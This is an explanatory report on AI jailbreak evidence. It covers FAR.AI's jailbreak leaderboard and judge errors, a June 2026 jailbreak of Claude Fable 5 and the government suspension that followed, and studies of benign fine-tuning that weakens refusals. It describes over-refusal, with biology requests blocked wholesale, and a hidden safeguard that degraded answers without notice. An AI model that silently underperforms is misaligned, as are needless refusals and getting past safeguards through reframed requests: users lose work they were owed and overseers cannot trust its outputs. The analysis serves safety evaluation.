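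Errors by the AI judge probably caused FAR.AI to undercount successful attacks. The judge scored each answer on whether it complied, whether it was relevant and how much of the expected harmful detail it contained. Team members checked 600 answers by hand and found that the judge wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the harmless answers but missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. It missed 24.7% of Gemini's harmful answers and, across all the models checked, a third of the harmful biology answers. The team calculated these figures after re-examining the cases where people and the judge disagreed, which lowered the Gemini figure from 31.5%. It didn't re-examine the cases where people and the judge agreed, so any mistakes they shared remain.

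The 75% threshold makes the judge's misses matter more. If the judge missed a quarter of harmful answers, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score only about 75%, right at the threshold. In biology, it would score about 67% and not count as universal. The misses are probably less evenly spread than this, since FAR.AI still recorded 231 expert-guided universal jailbreaks on Gemini. Even so, the lack of universal jailbreaks for biology is weaker evidence than it appears.

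The judge's miss rate is unknown for the strongest models. The team checked 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and, after the second review, found no harmful ones, so it couldn't measure how often the judge misses them. The check didn't include Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

Rohin Shah, director of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that the results "should not be interpreted as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security". He argued that jailbreaks differ in severity, and said that Google tests its models extensively and uses several layers of protection. His point about severity is fair, because FAR.AI checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct or would help someone cause harm. However, the requests weren't borderline by Gemini's own standards, since it either labelled them harmful or refused to process them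 when the team asked it to classify all 360. AISI also found that jailbroken answers are usually almost as accurate as unguarded ones, so it's unlikely that most of Gemini's were useless.

FAR.AI's dollar figures are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a real attack would cost, because they cover only the search for a jailbreak. They leave out the cost of building FAR.AI's tools, which took skilled people time. A provider that closes suspicious accounts would add to the cost, and an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. But an attacker who copies someone else's working jailbreak pays nothing to find it.

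The comparison also doesn't measure how often the guardrails block harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines refusals of harmful requests, including under common attacks, with answers to harmless ones.

### The Minimal Standard

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which includes a list of known attacks. Under the standard, providers should use reasonable, up-to-date defences so that neither the listed attacks nor easily discovered combinations of them can reliably get usable help with weapons or cyberattacks. The list covers attacks that some leading providers already defend against in live products. FAR.AI recommends overlapping defences, including filters on requests and answers and monitors that check the model's reasoning and internal activations. It suggests that governments could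 require the standard when they buy AI systems.

Failing the standard shows that a model has weaknesses other companies have already learned to prevent. Passing is much less informative, because the standard leaves out adaptive attacks and harms such as fraud, and FAR.AI tested models in conversation, not as agents with access to tools. An attack that works on 70% of requests in a domain also falls below the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak, although it could still be very useful to an attacker. Providers can also train their models against the published list of attacks, so a pass will become less informative unless FAR.AI keeps updating the list, as it plans to.

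FAR.AI tested the providers' own hosted models in June and July 2026, so its results don't cover later releases or versions that a deployer has fine-tuned. By December, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had compared how well 54 models, including newer ones from Google and OpenAI, resist jailbreaks used to get help with chemical or biological weapons. It measures the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which for chemical weapons was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures aren't comparable with FAR.AI's counts, because 1.4% of attempts can succeed even if no single jailbreak works on most requests.

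## The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak and suspension, June 2026

In June 2026, a reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 led the US government to restrict Anthropic's two most capable models, and every customer lost access to them three days after launch. The models came back with a stricter classifier. Most of the public evidence about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic, which had a large commercial stake in the outcome, or from an expert it consulted. The government's account comes mainly from unnamed officials.

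### From launch to return

Since April, Anthropic had offered its first model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected cyber defenders and software companies, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On June 9, Anthropic released a successor in two versions. Fable 5 was available to everyone, and its classifiers passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, offered to vetted partners in a defensive programme called Project Glasswing, was the same model without the cybersecurity classifiers.

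By launch, a bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours had produced no universal jailbreak. An outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. However, AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short testing window, and Anthropic wrote that completely preventing such jailbreaks was probably impossible.

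Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, also tested the guardrails and wrote a report, which Anthropic showed to Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security. According to her account in the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but fixed it when asked, which required finding the flaws. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. In one case, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

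On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon called administration officials about the report. At least five other companies had called by Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

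The US government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from using the model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m., while Opus 4.8 and the company's other models stayed available.

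On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on July 1.

### How the safety margin works

Anthropic's case that the jailbreak was minor depends on the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block on purpose. A simple calculation shows why a provider might want one. Suppose that missing a harmful request costs M and blocking a harmless one costs B. If a request has probability p of being harmful, blocking it is the better choice when

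p × M > (1 − p) × B, which is the same as p > B / (B + M).

If missing a harmful request is 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the classifier should block any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. About 99 in 100 of the requests just above that threshold are harmless. Misses are worse with a more dangerous model, so the provider has reason to block more harmless work. Anthropic hasn't published a ratio like this, but it widened the safety margin for Fable 5 because it considered the model more dangerous than its predecessors.

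After the relaunch, Anthropic published a list that sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic wants the classifiers to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models miss | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, block a large share as a margin |
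| Benign | Debugging, fixing simple or known flaws | Allow, though the margin catches some |

A jailbreak can therefore get an answer that the classifiers normally block but that isn't dangerous. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, as distinct from a narrow harmful jailbreak, which unlocks one specific dangerous ability, and a universal one. On June 30 the company classified every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by then as minor.

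The margin also makes jailbreaks harder to count. If testers count every answer to a normally blocked request as a bypass, a provider that blocks more harmless requests could look weaker than one that never tried to block them, because its guardrails give testers more to bypass. To compare the two, testers need to know what each jailbreak unlocked.

### Whether the jailbreak mattered

In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws from Amazon's report. Every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing that other models didn't already offer. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and gave no success rates, so it is unclear whether the weaker models were as reliable.

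The exploit demonstration also weakens the claim that the technique only reached into the margin. Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk dual use, which it wants to block, so one output seems to have fallen into a category meant to be blocked, even if weaker models could produce it too. Anthropic's June 12 statement mentioned only the discovery of "previously known, minor vulnerabilities", and the demonstration appeared in its June 30 account.

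Moussouris said she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report. She argued that the researchers had not bypassed a guardrail, because defenders need AI to find, fix and test flaws. She also predicted that any attempt to block this behaviour would make the model less useful for defence. She is well qualified, as she advises the Commerce Department and helped write the international standards for reporting software flaws. But Anthropic chose her, and no one chosen by the government has published a technical assessment of the report to compare with hers.

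Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". The letter is useful evidence about how defenders work but weaker evidence about the jailbreak, because Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read the report. The letter also conflicts with Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model.

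An administration official told Axios that officials did not see other models as national security threats, because those models fell short of Mythos's level. By the government's reasoning, Fable 5 was a threat even though weaker models could find the same flaws. Only Fable 5's classifiers kept the public from using Mythos-level abilities, and a plain request had got past them.

Amazon's test can't settle whether the same approach would have unlocked those abilities. The researchers used publicly known flaws, which may have been in a model's training data, and flaws they had planted. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the test was unlikely to expose one because every leading model can find the flaws it used. A better test would use code with flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find and check whether Fable 5 repaired them. Classifiers have difficulty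 screening for such flaws because a request to fix a file looks the same whether the flaw is trivial or extremely hard to find.

The government also complained about how Anthropic responded. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" in handling the release, and that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access when it learned of it, "rather than dismissing as isolated". This complaint could be justified even if the jailbreak was minor, but it is hard to assess because, as Kahn notes, it remains unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic. A slow response also wouldn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had deliberately given to trusted partners without the cybersecurity classifiers.

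Politics may have played a part. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models after a contract dispute with the Pentagon. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, that the administration's hostility to the company raised "serious questions" about its motives. Others blamed Anthropic's marketing. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, said that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

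Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) criticizes the guardrails more bluntly, saying that Anthropic sold Fable 5 as the safe version and people got past its restrictions within days. That criticism is fair of anyone who expected the classifiers to block every attempt, but Anthropic had promised only that jailbreaks would be narrow or take substantial resources to find. The Amazon technique was narrow, and FAR.AI's tests that summer found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

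### A draft scale for severity

The two sides had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

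- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. Assessors can raise it, for example if a fix will take a long time, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the level is CJS-0.

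Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw when it became public in December 2021, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, but today the gain is zero because every security scanner already detects it. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the severity is lower now because attackers have other ways to find the flaw.

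By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would rate CJS-0. It would score high for discoverability because it used an ordinary request, but that wouldn't raise the level if weaker models could do everything the technique unlocked. An official who thought the technique might also work on harder flaws would score its capability gain above zero and could assign a much higher level. The two sides therefore disagreed about capability gain, and the scale doesn't settle that disagreement.

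Measuring severity against other available tools makes sense for estimating harm, but it also means that a jailbreak of Fable 5 counts as less severe whenever a competitor releases a similar model with weak guardrails, even if Anthropic fixes nothing. The provider also has an interest in a low score, and the factor that most influences the score is capability gain, which the provider can test most easily on its own models.

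Anthropic already used this vocabulary in September, when it reported that it had found no evidence of a "critical-severity jailbreak" for its newest model, Fable 5.1. This assurance is weaker than the one at Fable 5's launch, which was that testers had found no universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak that was hard to find and use might be rated only high severity, not critical.

### What the fix cost

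Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the company says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The 99% figure applies to one technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles variations or unrelated attacks.

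The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Customers knew precisely what the fix blocked, but Anthropic gave no figure for the increase in flagged requests, so they could not tell how much it would disrupt their work. The affected work included debugging and repairing simple flaws, which Anthropic lists as benign. Moussouris had correctly said that blocking the behaviour would hurt defenders, although the claim that nobody could meaningfully block it was wrong. In July Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders and burn excess compute".

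Anthropic also started a programme for researchers to report possible jailbreaks and set up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It promised the government earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards. These measures address the complaint about Anthropic's response more directly than the classifier does.

False positives were even more common in biology. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, because a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 scored 93% on the GPQA Diamond science questions, which put it in second place. When the testers counted its refusals as wrong answers, it scored 56% and fell to 94th.

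Diversions fell by 85% after Anthropic revised its biology classifier in August. If the revised classifier still catches everything it should, and people were asking similar questions before and after the change, Fable 5 could safely have answered most of the requests diverted at launch. Many were everyday questions about symptoms or lab results. Anthropic still diverts requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and acknowledges that this makes Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. Harmful requests are hard to separate from legitimate ones because legitimate research can also involve dangerous substances. For example, scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

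In September Anthropic also relaxed the cybersecurity rules, allowing Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities but not to write exploits for them. Less than three months earlier, the government had suspended Fable 5 over a report that it could be made to find vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that users of its coding tool would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Part of that drop comes from the looser rules, not from a more accurate classifier. If the comparison is with the stricter July version, another part only reverses the increase that the fix had caused.

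Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, said that by then his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Even after the changes, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a guide for Amazon's cloud customers, warns that refusal rates are "materially higher" than on previous Claude models and tells developers to plan for refusals as a normal response.

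Fable 5.2, released on November 9, keeps strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations that need fewer restrictions can apply for Mythos 5.2 through two recently expanded verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. This shifts some of the work from classifiers, which have to infer a user's purpose from the text, to checks on who the user is.

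### The safeguard that users could not see

Anthropic at first hid the safeguard against using Fable 5 to develop frontier AI models, which covered work such as designing the systems used to train them. Anthropic was concerned that Fable 5 could speed up competitors who might not have adequate safeguards. The safeguard made Fable 5's answers worse without notice to the user, instead of refusing requests or switching models.

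Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes a passage from the model's system card that lists three possible methods: changing the prompt, using steering vectors (patterns added to the model's activations to push its behaviour in one direction), and fine-tuning a small part of the model. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected the covert limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Users could not tell whether their own requests were affected.

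The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that he could no longer trust the model for his own work. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day of the launch. Flagged requests would instead go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as cybersecurity and biology requests already did when flagged.

Anthropic explained that attackers can probe a visible safeguard and learn from each refusal, so it has to be more robust, which takes longer to build. It said a hidden safeguard can be narrower and cause fewer false positives (reproduced in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). The company's developer account, ClaudeDevs, warned that making the safeguards visible would cause more false positives until the classifiers improved (*Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards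 visible after backlash*).

The argument about probing is sound, but hiding the safeguard meant that nobody outside Anthropic could find its errors. A researcher who gets a refusal can appeal or use another model, but one who gets a weakened answer without being told may put it into a product, or blame their own method when an experiment fails. A deployer testing the model would have recorded the weakened answers as its normal performance.

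Deployers can now see when a classifier has blocked a request. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the request returns a normal response marked as a refusal, usually with a code for the policy area.

| Code | What the request might involve | Charge for a refusal before any output |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | Malware or exploits | No |
| bio | Dangerous laboratory methods | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Developing competing AI models | Yes |
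| reasoning_extraction | Getting the model to reveal its internal reasoning | Yes |
| general_harms | Other breaches of the usage policy | No |

Anthropic charges for refusals in some categories to make large-scale attempts to get past its guardrails more expensive. It chose the categories where it measures few false positives. "Cyber" is not one of them, which suggests that the guardrails still often wrongly block cybersecurity requests.

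Deployers can have the service retry a refused request on another Claude model. They can accept the one Anthropic recommends or name up to three from a list of permitted models. For about an hour after a switch, the service may send later messages in the same conversation straight to the fallback model, so one false positive can lower the quality of a whole conversation. The response identifies the model that answered, but a deployer that doesn't record this may not notice the change.

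### What customers could decide

Customers got no notice before Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on June 12, and the order contained no details that would have helped them predict how long the suspension would last. Even a US company whose users were all citizens lost access, because Anthropic could not separate permitted users from prohibited ones. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed their own controls for checking users' nationality. Such checks might help a company comply with a future order, but only if the provider can keep the service running for users who pass them.

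Deployers could switch to Opus 4.8, which remained available, or to another provider's model, and those that had already tested a replacement could do so the same evening. The automatic fallback would not have made this switch for them, because it retries a request only when a safety classifier has refused it, not after server errors or overload. It also offers only Anthropic's models. Deployers that wanted protection against losing a model, or the whole provider, had to build their own fallback.

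Customers also couldn't set the safety margin, before or after the suspension. They could report false positives, appeal blocked requests or, for some kinds of work, apply for a less restricted model. At launch, Anthropic required all Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it could look for misuse. A company that could not accept this had to use a less capable model until September, when Anthropic began allowing eligible customers to use Fable without data retention.

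Fable 5 returned on July 1 under the same name but with a different classifier. A company that had tested it on its own code in June could not assume the results still held, especially for debugging. The company could rerun the tests, but it couldn't keep the old classifier if the new one blocked too much of its work.

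## The 2023 fine-tuning experiment and its replications

Soon after OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested whether the model still refused harmful requests after fine-tuning. Their paper, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), found that benign fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. Most later studies have also found that refusals weaken, but the size of the effect varies so much, sometimes between two runs of the same training, that a deployer can't predict it from any single figure.

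### The original experiment

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat. GPT-3.5 Turbo ran on OpenAI's servers, where customers could choose only the training data and the number of epochs (complete passes through the data). For the benign tests on Llama-2-7b-Chat, the team followed Meta's recommended settings.

The team designed some of its training data to remove refusals. After training on 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo fully complied with 91.8% of harmful test requests and Llama-2 with 80.0%. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that deliberate retraining could remove refusals from 15 open-weight models with very little data.

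The benign tests used three public datasets meant for teaching models to follow instructions. Alpaca has about 50,000 instructions, with answers from an older OpenAI model. Dolly has about 14,600 examples written by employees of the software company Databricks. LLaVA-Instruct has 80,000 pairs of images and text, and the team used it only on Llama-2, after connecting the model to a system that processes images. To imitate a developer who had taken no precautions, the team removed examples that touched on safety, 1,902 from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly. This may have made the damage somewhat worse than it would have been with the full datasets.

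The team sent each model 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibited. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that scored 5. On 400 answers, GPT-4 agreed well with people about which were harmful, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement).

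| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | After one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, which the team used in both tests. Llama-2 fully complied with one of the 330 requests before training on Alpaca and about 53 afterwards, far too large a change to be due to chance. Both models still fully complied with fewer than half of the requests, so benign fine-tuning did much less damage than fine-tuning meant to weaken refusals. The damage varied by category, with malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning consistently among those where the models got worse.

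### Replications on newer models

The largest replication is by Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open-weight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Most runs used low-rank adapters and only 1,600 training examples. The team sent each version 288 harmful requests and used an AI judge to label whether it complied. No people checked the labels, but a second AI judge from a different model family agreed on 98.7% of the answers from the adapter runs on the seven main models.

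Cao and colleagues counted refusals as weakened if the share of harmful requests that a model answered rose by at least ten percentage points. On the seven main models, fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 adapter runs, Dolly in 18 of 21, and Code-Alpaca, a set of programming instructions, in 15 of 21. The median rises were 22, 22 and 15 points respectively. The share also rose in the other nine runs, by 2 to 10 points.

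Narrower datasets mostly left refusals intact. After training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, or on medical exam questions, nearly every model's rate of answering harmful requests stayed within a few percentage points of where it started. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, whose rate rose by 23 to 35 points after training on GSM8K. Training on GSM8K slightly lowered the rate for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.7% to 0.3%. Deployers therefore can't assume that a dataset that was safe for another model will be safe for theirs.

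Two smaller tests had similar results. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that two versions of Llama 3, which had refused every harmful test request, answered 59.6% and 85.7% of them after researchers trained all of the models' weights on 100 Alpaca examples. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes a repeat of the Dolly experiment on Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models. After training, their answers to harmful requests averaged between 0.20 and 0.30 on StrongReject's scale from 0 to 1, substantially higher than before.

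The evidence is therefore strong that fine-tuning open-weight chat models on general instruction data weakens their refusals. It is weaker for other cases. None of the open-weight models in these studies has more than 32 billion parameters, so the largest ones that companies can download were not tested. Cao and colleagues also tried a model that reasons before it answers, but the comparison failed because fine-tuning on instruction data made the model almost stop reasoning. The model had also answered 44% of harmful requests before any fine-tuning, so it had fewer refusals to lose.

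### How far the scores move

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, wanted to compare ways of preventing the damage, but first had to check whether they could measure it reliably. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and Dolly, using 14,624 examples from each to keep the amount of training equal. They repeated every run with five random seeds and saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model, after each of five epochs. With some extra runs, this produced 150 checkpoints.

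A random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples, and nobody chooses it for its effect on safety. Fraser and colleagues also varied the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words, using settings of 0 and 0.7. At 0, the model always picks the most probable next word, so it should answer the same request the same way each time. At 0.7, its answers may vary.

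The test was SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests with its own AI judge. In the largest gap between random seeds, Llama-3.2-1B answered 73% of the requests after four epochs on Dolly with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests. Scores also varied when a single checkpoint was tested five times at temperature 0.7, and the spread was generally wider for fine-tuned models than for the originals. One fine-tuned model scolded the user for a racist request on one try and wrote xenophobic abuse on another.

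Raising the temperature from zero to 0.7 increased the average harmfulness of the Llama models but made no clear difference for the Mistral models. Even for Llama, the ranges for the two temperatures overlapped so much that a team with only one run could have concluded the opposite.

Harmfulness rose in every open-weight case, but it is unclear whether this counts as a replication. Although the paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, it links to the versions Meta and Mistral released without instruction tuning. If the team used those versions, the models had few trained refusals to lose, and the rise is weak evidence that fine-tuning weakens refusals. The differences between seeds are still informative. The team also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, and it became safer on average, probably because OpenAI had added its own safeguards.

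Other choices can change the score much more than the seeds did in this study. The table shows how many harmful requests the same model answered after training on the same dataset.

| What differed between the results | Model and training data | Lowest | Highest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate and batch size | Llama-2-7b-Chat, Alpaca | 15.8% | 46.4% | Qi and colleagues |
| Test requests and judge | Llama-2-7b-Chat, Alpaca | 5.2% | 16.1% | Qi and colleagues |
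| Random seed | Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 34.4% | 59.0% | Cao and colleagues |
| Random seed | Qwen3-14B, Code-Alpaca | 10.1% | 35.8% | Cao and colleagues |

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and the batch size is the number of examples the model processes per step. Larger steps and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more. The 16.1% in the original table came from Meta's recommended settings, which were among the gentlest that Qi and colleagues tried. The 5.2% came from the same fine-tuned model, but was measured with a public set of requests and a check for stock refusal phrases instead of scoring by GPT-4.

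The gap between the two Qwen3-14B results is the widest between seeds in Cao and colleagues' adapter runs, where the median gap was five points. Llama-3.1-8B's results varied even more after full fine-tuning on Dolly, from 53.5% to 84.4%. In 4 of the 40 model-dataset combinations in the adapter runs, the model counted as weakened with some seeds but not others, so a team that trained once could have reached either conclusion.

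Comparisons between training methods are also unreliable. Qi and colleagues found that after training on Alpaca, Llama-2 had a harmfulness rate of 25.2% with low-rank adapters and 16.1% with full fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues found the reverse with Llama-3.1-8B, which answered an average of 47% of harmful requests after adapter training on Alpaca and 79% after full fine-tuning. Batch size explains part of the disagreement. Qi and colleagues used a batch size of 16 for the adapters and 128 for full fine-tuning. When they used 16 for both, the rate for full fine-tuning rose to 23.6%. Neither study shows that one method is safer in general.

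### Whether the training was realistic

Companies fine-tune a model to improve it at some task, and they normally choose the training settings by checking whether it has improved. Most safety studies skip that check. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, training GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca lowered its score on MT-Bench, a test of general ability, from 8.00 to 6.68 out of 10. The researchers had expected a drop and used Alpaca only as a stand-in for a company's own data. Few companies would deploy a model that had lost so much ability unless it had become much better at their particular task.

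Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, argue that such settings are arbitrary and that researchers should choose them as a company would. Three of the four researchers also worked on Fraser and colleagues' study. The team trained four models on five datasets, with four adapter settings and five epochs each, producing 400 checkpoints. A program can check the answers in four of the datasets, so the team could pick the checkpoint that was best at its task. They tested safety with 1,840 questions from four collections and used two AI judges. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, checks for harmful content, while SORRY-Bench's judge checks for compliance.

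The table shows the share of answers that Llama Guard flagged as harmful. For each dataset, it gives the result for the most accurate checkpoint.

| Training data | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| GSM8K (maths) | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science10k (science with reasoning) | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
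| ARC (multiple choice) | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |
| BoolQ (true or false) | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

The share fell in five of the 16 cases and rose by less than three points in eight. The two largest rises, for the Qwen models trained on ARC, probably come mostly from errors by the judge, Llama Guard. ARC's answers are single letters, and models trained on it began answering safety questions with single letters too, many of which Llama Guard flagged as unsafe. It also flagged a model trained on BoolQ for replying "FALSE" to a request for help with hiding a killing. Such answers don't help anyone commit a crime, but they also don't show that the model would refuse if it could still write full sentences.

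The choice of test mattered even when the answers were coherent. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench's questions but less safe on a set of 500 clearly malicious requests. Results also differed between the two judges. For Llama-3.2-1B, the share of answers judged harmful sometimes fell during training while the share judged compliant rose. Both results can be correct, since a model can comply with a request without producing anything harmful.

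These results are a good reason to distrust exact figures, but they don't overturn the original finding. The table covers only datasets with short, checkable answers. Cao and colleagues also found that such data usually does little damage, and the large effects in their study came from open-ended instructions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues did train on Alpaca, but they couldn't select a best checkpoint for it because it has no standard measure of success. Their approach is therefore hardest to apply to open-ended instructions, which seem to do the most harm.

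The studies also differ on whether safety recovers with longer training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety generally fell in the first two epochs and then improved, in some cases back to the original level. Fraser and colleagues found that harmfulness stayed high or kept rising over five epochs. For GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned on Alpaca, Qi and colleagues measured a harmfulness rate of 31.8% after one epoch, 27.3% after three and 23.0% after five. They suspected that the rate fell because the model had become worse at answering harmful requests, not because it refused more of them. Longer training is therefore not a reliable way to restore safety.

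### Testing a fine-tuned model once

A single test can reliably detect a large loss of refusals. If the share of harmful requests that a model answers rises from 1% to 10%, testing about 100 requests before training and 100 after will detect the change four times out of five, at the usual 95% confidence level. Many of the rises Cao and colleagues found were larger. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 requests before training and 2,300 after, although using the same requests in both tests can reduce the number. A small test that finds no change can therefore rule out a large loss of refusals, but it can't rule out a doubling in the share of harmful requests answered when that share was low to begin with.

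The deployer also has to test the original model in the same way. Ministral-8B answered 24.3% of the harmful requests in Cao and colleagues' test before any fine-tuning, and between 21.9% and 28.1% after training on the maths or medical questions. Someone who tested only the fine-tuned version would probably blame the training for a weakness the original model already had.

One answer per request may not be enough, because a model's answers to the same request can get different verdicts. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to each of four open-weight models without further fine-tuning. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18–28% of requests got different verdicts (refusal, partial help or compliance) on different tries. The least stable requests were mostly for copyrighted text,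 so the instability was less dangerous than it looks from the percentages alone. Even at temperature zero, 5–12% of requests changed verdict, partly because of hardware rounding differences and partly because the judge was inconsistent.

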